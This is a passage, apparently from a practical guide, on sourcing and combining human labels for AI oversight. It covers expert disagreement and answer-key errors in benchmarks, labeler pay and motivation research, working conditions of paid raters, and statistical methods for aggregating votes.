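Even experts do not always give the same label. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, people working in the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.42 assuming 50% agreement by chance. The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT in 2022 agreed about as often (72.6%), though on different tasks.

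Some of this disagreement is reasonable. Two engineers may agree that two reports are sound and still differ on which one a client would prefer. A model that OpenAI trained to imitate the experts agreed with them 66% of the time, five points below the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. This small gap doesn't show that the model judges almost as well as an expert, because its disagreements with the experts could be over serious mistakes rather than matters of taste.

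Experts can disagree even when a question should have one correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions that specialists wrote to test AI models. Before publication, its organizers had university experts review two samples of 200 questions, and the question writers could respond to objections. After the second round, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public questions, and noted that such rates are often higher in health and medicine.

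### Mistakes in experts' answer keys

Later audits found more problems, although they counted different things.

| Audit of Humanity's Last Exam | Questions examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The organizers' own | Samples of 200, all subjects | Experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | 16 had a wrong or physically impossible answer |
| Ansari and colleagues | 98 in physics that a model always missed | 86 had a faulty question or answer |
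| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 accepted unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved |

The 16 questions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) had wrong keys. The paper also excluded questions with more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, depended on a maximum number of load cycles. The key assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test that also caught ambiguous wording, missing assumptions and notation errors, so its figures do not mean that almost three quarters of the answers were wrong. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revisions.

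For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. The physicists attributed only eight of the 98 apparent failures on Humanity's Last Exam to the model, and four of the 152 on three other benchmarks, which took questions from textbooks, exams and similar sources. Most of the rest came from faulty materials or from grading software that rejected correct answers written in a different form.

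The more accurate a model is, the more reason a buyer has to recheck the answer key when the two disagree. Suppose the key is right 85% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model is right 40% of the time, the key is wrong in about 11% of the cases where exactly one of them is wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, that share rises to about 61%.

The corrected scores need more caution. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the auditors removed the faulty ones. But they had reviewed only questions the model kept missing, so removing 86 of them was bound to raise the score a lot. Faulty questions stayed in if the model's answer happened to match the answer key. The auditors could also see the model's answers, and a persuasive one might have swayed them.

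A benchmark in condensed matter physics gives better evidence, because the auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. The score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On a third benchmark, CritPt, the official answers were secret and the auditors derived their own. The model got 82.6% right even before they repaired any questions.

When a question needs expertise, an expert's answer is a better starting point than a crowd's, but one expert is not enough for a gold item that will decide who gets paid or which model looks safest. Humanity's Last Exam found that one reviewer sometimes knew a decisive fact that the others had missed, such as the result in a decades-old paper.

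### Narrow knowledge and shared habits

A professional title is weak evidence that someone can judge a particular item. Ansari and colleagues matched each problem to a physicist from its subfield. Even with a dozen physics advisers and dozens of auditors, they left 14 of CritPt's 70 challenges unexamined, partly because they lacked the expertise. Zhai and colleagues labeled each of their 689 unresolved questions with the kind of specialist it needed. A buyer can sort items into subfields in advance and ask candidates which ones they would decline.

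Experts' labels also reflect the habits of their work. Geophysicists who monitor earthquakes look for faults that are still active, while those planning carbon storage look for faults that seal, according to Prabhushankar and colleagues. The two groups could label the same image differently and each be correct for their own purpose. If a buyer hires only one kind of expert, the labels will agree well but may not suit the buyer's purpose.

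Checking experts against each other can't reveal a mistake they all learned. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that many answer keys treated percentage changes as if the same amount were added or subtracted every time. By that method, a $1,000 machine that loses 10% of its value each year is worth $800 after two years, instead of the correct $810. People who had all learned the shortcut would confirm each other's answers. A buyer can reduce this risk by hiring experts who trained in different places or do different jobs, and by asking them to cite a source or show a calculation.

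Cost limits how many expert labels a buyer can get. If each comparison takes an hour, as in GDPval, three experts judging each of 1,000 comparisons would need 3,000 hours. At $150 an hour, a rate some intermediaries offer, the labels would cost $450,000 before any fees. The same experts could write and check 100 gold items for a small fraction of that.

### Lived experience as expertise

People can gain expert knowledge from living with a problem as well as from studying it. Newcomers to Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) often struggle to find a meeting because local branches keep their own lists. *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation* (Rubya, Numainville and Yarosh, 2020) compared three groups who checked data that software had collected from AA websites: ordinary Mechanical Turk workers, Mechanical Turk workers who said they belonged to AA or a similar fellowship,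 and unpaid members of InTheRooms, an online recovery community.

| | General crowdworkers | Crowdworkers who reported membership | Recovery-community volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this page list meetings? | 56.4% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Are this meeting's details right? | 71.5% | 73.5% | 76.9% |
| Did the software miss a meeting? | 79.8% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Recruiting time | About a week | Two weeks | Two months |
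| Cost per person, with fees and advertising | $3.13 | $3.18 | $13.33 |

The community volunteers' lead was largest on the task that depended most on knowing how AA works. General crowdworkers often mistook pages of social events or office hours for lists of meetings. The differences were not statistically significant on the task of finding meetings that the software had missed, which mainly required people to spot an entry without highlighting and draw a box around it.

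Volunteers also admitted uncertainty more often, answering "not sure" on 9.5% of the pages in the first task, compared with 2.1% for general crowdworkers. The accuracy figures exclude those answers and anyone who gave more than three of them, so they may exaggerate the volunteers' lead. But a labeler who knows when to decline is valuable, because the buyer can send the item to someone else.

Accuracy depended heavily on where the experienced labelers were recruited. Crowdworkers who reported AA membership, the middle group, were only four points more accurate than the general group on the first task and 12 points less accurate than the volunteers, although they took about as long as the volunteers. Some had probably invented their membership to get the work. The screening quiz asked them to complete a well-known AA principle, which anyone could look up. Motivation may also explain part of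 the gap, since the volunteers wanted to help newcomers and the crowdworkers were there for pay.

Lived experience is as narrow as other kinds of expertise. Someone with ten years in AA can recognize a meeting list and may know which chatbot replies would put a newcomer off, but a question about the dose of a withdrawal drug still needs a doctor or pharmacist.

### A test with 100 items

A buyer who is unsure whether a task needs experts can find out by having each group label the same 100 items.

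1. Choose the items from the real work and include plenty of wrong AI answers, ideally about half. If 90 of the 100 answers were right, someone who approved everything would score 90%. Failed tests and users' complaints are good places to look for wrong ones.
2. Have five people from each non-expert group label every item alone, with the time they would have in practice and without an AI's opinion. Take the majority's label.
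3. Have two experts in the exact subject label the items separately, without seeing anyone else's labels, and let them answer "the question is unclear".
4. List every item on which a majority differs from an expert or the experts differ from each other. Ask a third expert to settle these from sources, without knowing who gave which label.
5. Recheck ten of the items on which everyone agreed, because the groups may share a mistake.

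The reasons for the differences matter more than their number. Suppose the crowdworkers' majority label differs from the experts' label on 20 items, and the third expert decides that the crowd was wrong on 12, the experts were wrong on three and the question was unclear on five. The buyer should rewrite the five unclear questions, since no labeler could have answered them reliably, and correct the three wrong expert labels before using those items as gold items.

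The buyer can judge whether the task needs experts by looking at the crowd's 12 mistakes. If ten of them concern drug interactions, the buyer needs a pharmacist for those questions and can leave the others to crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers missed errors they could have found by opening a link or running the code, they may need only more time and an instruction to check. But if they read carefully and still accepted wrong answers on many subjects because the explanations sounded right, adding more crowdworkers will not help.

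Twelve mistakes on 95 clear questions is 13%, but with so few items the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 21%. Even 21% might be tolerable for judging the tone of a chatbot's greetings, but 7% is too high if the mistakes are wrong doses for children. In that case, the buyer can hire the experts without labeling more items first.

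## Recruiting, paying and keeping labelers

Higher pay brings in more labels but seldom makes them more accurate, so a buyer who has found a suitable group must also decide what pay should depend on and what else might keep good labelers working carefully.

### What a higher rate buys

In 2009 Mason and Watts paid people online to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order, assigning them to three pay levels without telling them. According to The Penn Gazette's report of a lecture by Watts, people on higher pay kept going for longer but were no more accurate, so those who were already doing badly handed in more bad work. A bonus for accuracy made no measurable difference.

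Mason and Watts suspected that workers use the rate itself to judge what the work is worth. Workers who were paid more also thought the work was worth more, so the higher rate didn't motivate them more. The payment scheme mattered more than the rate. Paying only for a completed set of answers got better work for less money than paying for each answer.

In a 2011 study by Rogstadius and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers counted infected blood cells in images. Higher pay did not make their counts more accurate, but describing the client as a nonprofit did.

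Bonuses for good work have a mixed record. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus alone affected neither effort nor quality. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, effort and quality rose if the second bonus was larger than the first and fell if it was smaller. A buyer who cuts a bonus may therefore get worse work afterward.

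Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that bonuses improved quality on some tasks. Bonuses are most likely to help when labelers make mistakes out of haste, such as not opening a link, because they can't make up for missing knowledge, such as which drugs interact.

Another option is to pay people for predicting what other labelers will answer. In *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters*, workers paid this way were the most accurate. The scheme could help a buyer who has few gold items, but it is unsuitable for questions of value because it pays people with unusual opinions to hide them.

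### Telling labelers what the work is for

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) tested whether giving workers a purpose improves their work. They hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India to click the center of each cell in medical images. They paid 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the next, and so on down to 2 cents.

One group of labelers learned that they were marking tumor cells and that their labels would help cancer researchers. A second group got only instructions for marking "objects of interest". A third group got the same instructions as the second, along with a warning that their labels would be discarded.

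| What workers heard | Labeled at least one image | Labeled five or more | Cells marked within two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work helps cancer researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| No purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| Nobody will keep the labels | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

Giving people a purpose made them more likely to take part and to label many images, but it did not significantly improve quality. The warning did not significantly reduce the amount of work, but it lowered quality by about 7 percentage points per image. The gap in the table is only about 4 points because the table counts every worker equally, and people who labeled many images were probably responsible for much of the loss.

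The warning may have worked because people took it to mean that nobody would check their labels. Workers who saw it did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than workers who were given no purpose. If workers did assume this, a buyer who wants careful labels should tell labelers that someone will look at their work, and a statement of purpose will mainly help with recruiting.

### When a small payment does harm

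Some economists and psychologists argue that paying people to do something can weaken their own wish to do it, an effect called crowding out. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a well-known example, in which school students collected for charity door to door. Students offered 1% of what they raised collected less than those offered nothing. Students offered 10% collected more than the 1% group but still less than the unpaid group. A tiny payment may lead people to see a good deed as poorly paid work.

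The students were helping a good cause, whereas many crowdworkers work for the money. Chandler and Kapelner cite a 2010 survey in which Mechanical Turk was the main source of income for 27% of Indian workers and 14% of American ones. Most such workers would presumably leave if a buyer stopped paying them.

Workers who need the money can still enjoy the work. *More than fun and money* surveyed 431 Mechanical Turk workers and found that pay and other external rewards strongly affected how long they worked, but many cared more about enjoyment, including variety and freedom in how they did the task. Rogstadius and colleagues found that pay and a good cause reinforced each other rather than one crowding out the other.

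Crowding out is therefore a reason for volunteer projects to be cautious about paying members a few cents per label, but it does not justify paying crowdworkers less.

### Double or nothing

A labeler who earns the same for every answer has a reason to guess when she is unsure. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment rule that gives her a financial reason to skip the question instead. The rule works only for questions with a right answer, because it depends on gold items.

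Suppose a buyer hides three gold items in a batch of 50. The labeler may skip any item. Her bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles for each gold item she gets right. Skipping a gold item leaves the bonus unchanged, but one wrong answer on a gold item reduces it to zero.

| Result on the three gold items | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Three right | 80 cents |
| Two right, one skipped | 40 cents |
| One right, two skipped | 20 cents |
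| Three skipped | 10 cents |
| Any wrong | Nothing |

Suppose her answers to the other gold items have brought the bonus to 20 cents. If she skips the last one, she keeps the 20 cents. If she answers and her chance of being right is p, she gets either 40 cents or nothing, an average of 40p cents. This is more than 20 cents only if p is above 50%. The same threshold applies to any other starting amount, because a right answer always doubles it. Since she doesn't know which items are gold, her best plan is to answer every item on which she is more than 50% confident and skip the rest.

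Suppose each item has four possible answers, and the labeler is 90%, 80% and 40% sure of her best guesses on the three gold items.

- If she skips only the third item, she has a 72% chance of earning 40 cents, for an average of 28.8 cents.
- If she answers all three, she has a 28.8% chance of earning 80 cents, for an average of 23 cents.
- If she answers only the first, she has a 90% chance of earning 20 cents, for an average of 18 cents.

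Many oversight labels are answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cited page supports a claim. The buyer has to set a threshold above 50% for these, because a person choosing between two answers always thinks her best guess is at least 50% likely to be right. In Shah and Zhou's general rule, each right answer multiplies the bonus by 1 divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the multiplier is 1.25, and the bonus has to start at about 41 cents to reach the same maximum of 80 cents.

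Shah and Zhou proved that taking away the whole bonus for one mistake, harsh as it seems, is the only rule that meets two modest conditions. First, skipping must be the better choice below the threshold, and answering the better choice above it. Second, the rule must pay the minimum, here nothing, to someone who is wrong on every gold item she attempts.

The proof begins with a labeler who is exactly 50% sure. Answering and skipping must be worth the same to her, so the payment for skipping has to be the average of the payments for a right and a wrong answer. If a labeler gets one gold item wrong and skips the other two, she earns nothing, by the second condition. This zero must be the average of what she would have earned by answering the second item right and by answering it wrong. Payments can't be negative, so both must be zero. The same argument applies to the third item, so one wrong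 answer always costs the whole bonus. Because a wrong answer pays nothing, a right one must pay twice as much as a skip.

The double-or-nothing rule also pays little to people who don't try. Adding up separate payments of 26.7 cents for each right gold answer and 13.3 cents for each skip would also reward honest skipping. But someone who guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would then earn 40 cents on average, compared with 10 cents under double or nothing.

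Shah and Zhou tried their rule on nine Mechanical Turk tasks, with 35 workers per task for each payment scheme. Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they attempted, at about the same cost or less. On the multiple-choice tasks, majority votes also usually contained fewer errors, often half as many or fewer. But the comparison group had no skip button, so some of the improvement may have come from the button rather than the payment rule. The workers also had only brief exposure to the rule, and Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary.

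Even good labelers will often lose the bonus. Someone who is right on 95% of the items she answers will lose it 14% of the time with three gold items and 40% of the time with ten. A gold item with the wrong answer in the key is worse, because it takes the bonus from everyone who answers correctly. A buyer should therefore have several people check the gold items, keep them secret and pay the bonus on top of a fair wage. Skipped items also show which questions to send to an expert.

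### How few volunteers do most of the work

Volunteers can supply a great deal of labor. Sauermann and Franzoni, in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, studied the first 180 days of seven Zooniverse projects, in which 100,386 participants gave 129,540 hours. At $12 an hour, a typical wage for student research assistants in the United States, those hours would have cost $1.55 million. Buying the labels at Mechanical Turk's rates would have cost almost exactly the same.

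The value per project ranged from about $23,000 to $654,000, so a new project can't count on the average. The true saving is also smaller, because someone has to pay for the website, the recruiting and the staff who answer volunteers' questions. Zooniverse covers these costs mainly with grants.

The most active 10% of participants did 79% of the work on average, while the 73% who never came back after their first day did only 15%. Activity declined after each launch, apart from brief peaks, such as one that coincided with a *Time* magazine article about Planet Hunters. A project that needs labels for a year therefore has to keep recruiting.

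In six of the seven projects, the most active volunteers were also faster than the others, and they had mostly gained this speed over several visits. A project therefore loses more when one of them leaves than when a newcomer does.

If 500 volunteers followed this pattern and produced 10,000 labels, 50 of them would supply about 7,900. This matters little for pictures of galaxies as long as those 50 people are accurate, but labels on offensive jokes would mostly record 50 people's opinions. Limiting the number of labels per person would spread the influence more evenly, but the project would lose much of its supply of labels.

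### Fewer labels, more of them right

A project can change what volunteers do by telling them more about the work. For the study in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (Lyons and Zhang, 2019), Zooniverse invited 3,300 randomly chosen members to classify photographs of grazing land in Kenya. A third got a plain invitation. Another third also read that their work would advance crowd science and machine learning. The rest read that it would replace hired student assistants and save the researchers time.

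| Message | People who took part | Photographs with every question right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain invitation | 61 | 35% |
| Helps science and machine learning | 72 | 49% |
| Replaces paid students | 64 | 45% |

The extra sentence did not reduce the number of people who took part, but each person labeled fewer photographs. People who got the plain invitation labeled more than twice as many as those who read about the students. The only statistically significant difference in accuracy was between the science message and the plain invitation.

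Lyons and Zhang could not tell whether the messages attracted different people or made the same kind of people more careful. After adjusting for quality, output per person did not differ significantly among the three groups, though a larger sample might have shown an advantage for the plain invitation. A project that collects many votes per photograph may therefore prefer the plain invitation, while one that collects only one or two labels per item would do better with an invitation that gives more information.

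### Oversight tasks that could attract volunteers

Sauermann and Franzoni think volunteers suit work that isn't urgent and divides into small, independent pieces. They also expect more interest in subjects related to a hobby, such as astronomy, or to a widely recognized need, such as health. Most oversight work doesn't meet these conditions, though an open project to improve a chatbot's answers about birds or its command of a neglected language might.

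Some of it is simply dull. Few people would spend an evening checking whether a model copied the totals from 20,000 invoices correctly.

Other labeling work is disturbing. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of people who sort and annotate material to train a system that writes autopsy reports. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes Kenyan workers who moderate content and do the work behind sex chatbots. Volunteers could stop whenever the material upset them, which would protect them but leave the work undone. A project should be wary of anyone who is eager to see such material. An employer can limit workers' hours and pay for counseling.

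Volunteers are a poor fit for confidential work, such as reading users' private conversations or testing an unreleased model. They could sign a confidentiality agreement, but users may still object to strangers reading their messages, and a developer has little leverage over people it doesn't pay.

Urgent work needs someone on duty. Planet Hunters received about 300 hours of volunteer work a day in its first six months, but nobody could have predicted who would be online at a particular hour. If software flags a conversation in which a user seems to be planning an attack, the developer needs a reviewer whose job is to respond.

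### Unpaid work for profitable companies

Unpaid labeling can seem unfair. Arena, for example, sells analyses based on feedback that it doesn't pay for. The exchange still seems reasonable for most people, because visitors can use leading models for free, a vote takes little time and anyone can leave.

The case for not paying volunteers is weaker for the few who may do most of the work. Someone who gives a company 100 hours of careful labeling is doing a job, even if she enjoys it. A token payment might offend her and would not be a fair wage. The company could instead offer to hire her, or release the data so that others benefit too, as OpenAssistant did.

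Volunteers should at least know who profits. Telling them may not drive them away. In Lyons and Zhang's experiment, about the same number of people took part whether or not they were told they would replace paid students. But that was for university research, and people may feel differently about a company. The volunteers' consent also doesn't help the students who lose the work.

Unpaid work also favors people with spare time. According to Lyons and Zhang, most Zooniverse contributors who answered a survey had a degree and a job. A developer that wants labels from a wider range of people will probably have to pay some of them.

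### What paid labelers reported in 2025 and 2026

Paying people does not by itself make an arrangement fair. 凤凰网 describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who lost her marketing work to ChatGPT. An advertisement offering $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor's website, but she found it suspicious and left. A few weeks later, still out of work, she was invited to apply, and Mercor hired her. She had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her who the client was or what the project was for. She liked the work and the pay, but the project stopped without warning two days after she started, and a manager later announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on an apartment.

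Mercor sent her its next offer on a Sunday evening and asked her to join an introductory call 45 minutes after signing the contract. The task was to judge whether a chatbot had followed users' instructions and used a suitable tone. She was afraid that this work would disappear too, so she kept labeling until she had to sleep. Her later judgments that night may have been worse than her earlier ones, and the client had no obvious way to tell.

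Bianet reports that the better-paid workforce includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who face a very hard job market. Some may leave when they find permanent jobs, so a buyer can't assume today's experts will be available next year.

Conditions can also be poor for people who do steadier work. In May 2025, about 1,400 people rated AI output for Google through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, according to The Nation. One had no paid time off or holiday pay in his first year because the company classed him as temporary. Those who came through staffing agencies earned about two thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agencies took their share. Hundreds lost their jobs in early 2025. That February, a union complained to the US National Labor Relations Board that GlobalLogic had stopped workers from discussing pay and fired one who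 did (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*).

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, lists similar complaints from elsewhere in the United States, including low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and no protection for mental health. Workers also said they valued the flexibility. The report draws on a survey of 160 workers and 15 interviews, according to the Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which helped produce it. Unions want to recruit these workers and the sample is small, so the report is better evidence that the problems exist than of how common they are.

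Google answered some of this in September 2025, telling Wired that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employ the raters and are responsible for their working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers. This describes the contracts correctly, but Google decides what it pays GlobalLogic and how much work it orders, and both affect the raters. On pay, Mercor can point to The Star's figures, which show its 30,000 contractors receiving more than $4 million a day in total. That averages about $133 each, but it doesn't show how many days a year they have work.

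Outsiders often can't check such answers. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which labeling companies they used, according to SOMO, a Dutch organization that studies multinational companies. SOMO also found almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI.

The advertised rate is a poor guide to earnings, because workers may also spend unpaid time on training and looking for tasks. UCLA Anderson Review reports that UCLA researchers asked more than 900 Mechanical Turk workers how much time they spent searching. A worker who is paid $12 for an hour of labeling but spends 20 minutes finding it earns $9 an hour. A buyer should ask its supplier what workers earn per hour with unpaid time included, and how much notice they get before a project ends. It should also make sure that labelers can report unclear instructions without losing their place on the project, since a labeler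 who is afraid of losing work has good reason to guess and say nothing.

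## How many labels to collect and how to combine them

A buyer who can't afford an expert for every item can ask several crowdworkers and take the majority's answer. How well this works depends on how accurate each labeler is and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### What each extra vote adds

Suppose an odd number of labelers, n, answer a yes-or-no item. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever more than half of them are, which has this probability, as Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, explain:

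P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k above n/2

Here k is the number of correct votes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k labelers from n. Three labelers who are each 70% accurate are all correct 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are correct 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). Their majority vote is therefore correct 78.4% of the time.

| Accuracy of each labeler | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | 15 votes |
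|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.7% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 95.0% |
| 85% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Fifteen votes from labelers who are each right 70% of the time are together about as accurate as one expert who is right 95% of the time, so they save money only if an expert label costs more than 15 votes. If the labelers are right 85% of the time, three votes are almost as accurate as the expert and five are more accurate. A buyer who can raise labelers' accuracy from 70% to 85%, perhaps with clearer instructions, therefore saves at least ten votes per item. Extra votes still make the combined label less accurate where labelers are usually wrong, as they were about the persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

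Giving every labeler an equal vote can also waste a good labeler's accuracy. If the expert votes alongside two crowdworkers who are each 70% accurate, the majority is right 88.9% of the time, so the buyer would do better to use the expert's answer alone.

### More votes or more items

The money for a second vote on an item could instead pay for a label on a new one. An answer key needs every item to be right, which justifies repeated votes. Training and model comparisons draw on many items at once, so a few wrong labels may do less harm than having too few items.

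Sheng and colleagues used data on mushrooms to simulate the choice between collecting more labels on existing items and labeling new ones, assuming that new items cost nothing beyond the label. When labels were 60% accurate and the model already had 100 items, extra labels on those items improved the model more than new items did. With 80% accuracy and 50 items, new items were better. For ranking AI systems by human ratings, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each document gave more stable results than two ratings on half as many documents.

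Some items need many labels. In *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017), remarks that were ambiguous after the first few labels needed another 15 to 20 for a reliable result. Measuring how much people disagree also takes more labelers, though *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found little improvement beyond 20 per item.

### When labelers make the same mistakes

The figures in the table apply when labelers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that every labeler gets the same 10% of items wrong, for instance because the AI answer cites a real law that was repealed last year. The majority is then wrong on all of these items, so no number of votes can raise its accuracy above 90%.

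Labelers' individual accuracy doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of items are misleading, and each labeler gets all of those wrong and 94.4% of the rest right. Each labeler is then 85% accurate overall. If all their errors were independent, a majority vote of five would be 97.3% accurate, but in this case it is only 89.9% accurate.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is more often right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Dietrich and List object, in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, that jurors at a trial all see the same evidence. If that evidence points to the wrong person, adding jurors won't help. Labelers have the same problem if they all see only one AI answer and its explanation. A buyer can reduce it by having one labeler open the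 cited page and another redo the calculation.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that Condorcet's two assumptions, independence and competence, are in tension. In the example of the repealed laws, labelers' mistakes may be independent within the misleading items alone, but labelers are no longer right more than half the time on those items.

Weaker links between labelers' mistakes also reduce the value of extra votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for AI agents that applies equally to people. If ρ is the average correlation between two voters' being right, the share of right votes among N voters has this variance:

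p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

By this measure, N votes are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. When the correlation ρ is 0.2, fifteen votes are worth about four independent ones, and even a million are worth less than five.

A buyer can check for shared mistakes by collecting nine votes on each of at least 100 gold items. If individual labelers are 85% accurate but their majority vote is right on only 91% of the items, far below the 99.4% in the table, buying more votes of the same kind is probably a waste of money.

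### Giving some labelers more weight

Majority voting gives every labeler equal weight, even though some are better than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing the right answers. They developed the method for patient records. The table below is an invented example with five labelers and six items.

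| Item | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eli | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In a simplified version, each labeler has a single error rate, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone votes.

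1. Estimate the answers. The majority vote is a reasonable start, and it gives "yes" for item 6.
2. Estimate the error rates. Ana and Ben match five of the six majority answers, so they seem to be right five times for every mistake. Chloe, Dev and Eli match four, so they seem to be right twice for every mistake.
3. Estimate the answers again, using these rates. On item 6, Ana and Ben's votes count 5 × 5 = 25 for "no", and the other three count 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 for "yes". The odds are 25 to 8, so "no" now has a probability of 76%. The other five answers stay the same.
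4. Repeat. Ana and Ben now get 76% of a match for item 6, and the others get 24%. After similar adjustments on the other items, Ana and Ben's estimated accuracy rises to 93% and the others' falls to between 53% and 55%. The probability of "no" on item 6 rises to 99%. The software continues until the numbers stop changing.

Six items are far too few to justify that 99%. The method rates Ana and Ben highly largely because they always agree, and if Ben copied Ana's answers, it has counted one opinion twice. Further rounds would also push their estimated accuracy toward 100%, where it can get stuck. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, prevent this by capping the estimates.

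The full method estimates how often each labeler errs for each correct answer, and how common each answer is. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter work through an item that two labelers put in category 1 and a third puts in category 2. The method gives category 2 a probability of 89%, because only 20% of items belong to category 1 and the third labeler is the most accurate.

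### When reweighting helps and when it backfires

Reweighting helps most when a few good labelers work among many who guess. If ten of 100 labelers are always right and the other 90 flip coins, a majority vote is wrong about 15% of the time. Gao and Zhou prove that the Dawid-Skene method can do much better in such cases, given enough items, because the good labelers agree with each other more than the guessers do.

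They also describe a case in which the method backfires. Suppose 9,900 items are about law and 100 are about medicine. Half the labelers are 80% accurate on law and guess on medicine, while the other half are 80% accurate on medicine and guess on law. Because the second group guesses on nearly every item, the method gives it little weight, even on the medical items, where it should have the most. With enough labelers, a plain majority gets both subjects right, because the guesses tend to cancel out. A buyer who knows each item's subject can avoid the problem by running the method separately for each subject.

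In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) prove that no rule beats the majority vote if labelers are equally accurate, they are equally likely to err in either direction, and the rarer answer is more common than their mistakes. The last condition fails if, for example, 20% of AI answers are harmful and labelers are wrong 30% of the time. When two labelers then say "harmful" and one says "harmless", the answer is harmful only 37% of the time (0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3)). In a simulation with these rates and three votes per item, the majority was right 78.6% of the time and the best possible rule 84.1%. That rule labels every item with a two-to-one vote for "harmful" as harmless, so a buyer who worries more about missed harm than false alarms should have someone review those items.

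Purificato and colleagues also tried several methods on six real datasets. Dawid-Skene beat majority vote on one (94.0% against 90.5%) and lost on five, doing no better than chance on some of those. Where it did that badly, the software had probably settled on a useless solution, so these results are weak evidence of how the method usually performs. But a buyer without gold items might not have noticed the failure, and the wetland project ran the same risk.

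Such failures happen partly because the full Dawid-Skene method has to estimate a lot from little data. With five possible answers, it needs 20 error rates for every labeler, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that it often fits the noise in small datasets. Iterative weighted majority voting, which gives each labeler one weight, matched or beat plain majority voting on all six of Purificato and colleagues' real datasets. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) notes that Dawid-Skene also needs the same categories for every item, so it doesn't directly suit multiple-choice questions whose options differ from one question to the next.

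Majority voting is a sensible default. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that it beat most of the more elaborate methods on many real datasets. A buyer can switch to reweighting the votes if that does better on gold items, whose correct labels are already known.

Reweighting can still help find doubtful labels, because it attaches a probability to each one. Passonneau and Carpenter had 228 Mechanical Turk workers choose the meanings of 45 words, each in about 1,000 sentences, with up to 25 votes per sentence. For 42 of the words, at least 80% of the labels had an estimated probability above 99%. The final labels cost 33 cents each, compared with 70 cents for labels from trained students, who usually worked alone. The crowd was cheaper partly because each vote cost little more than a cent. There was no trusted answer key for checking which group was more accurate.

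### Letting labelers argue

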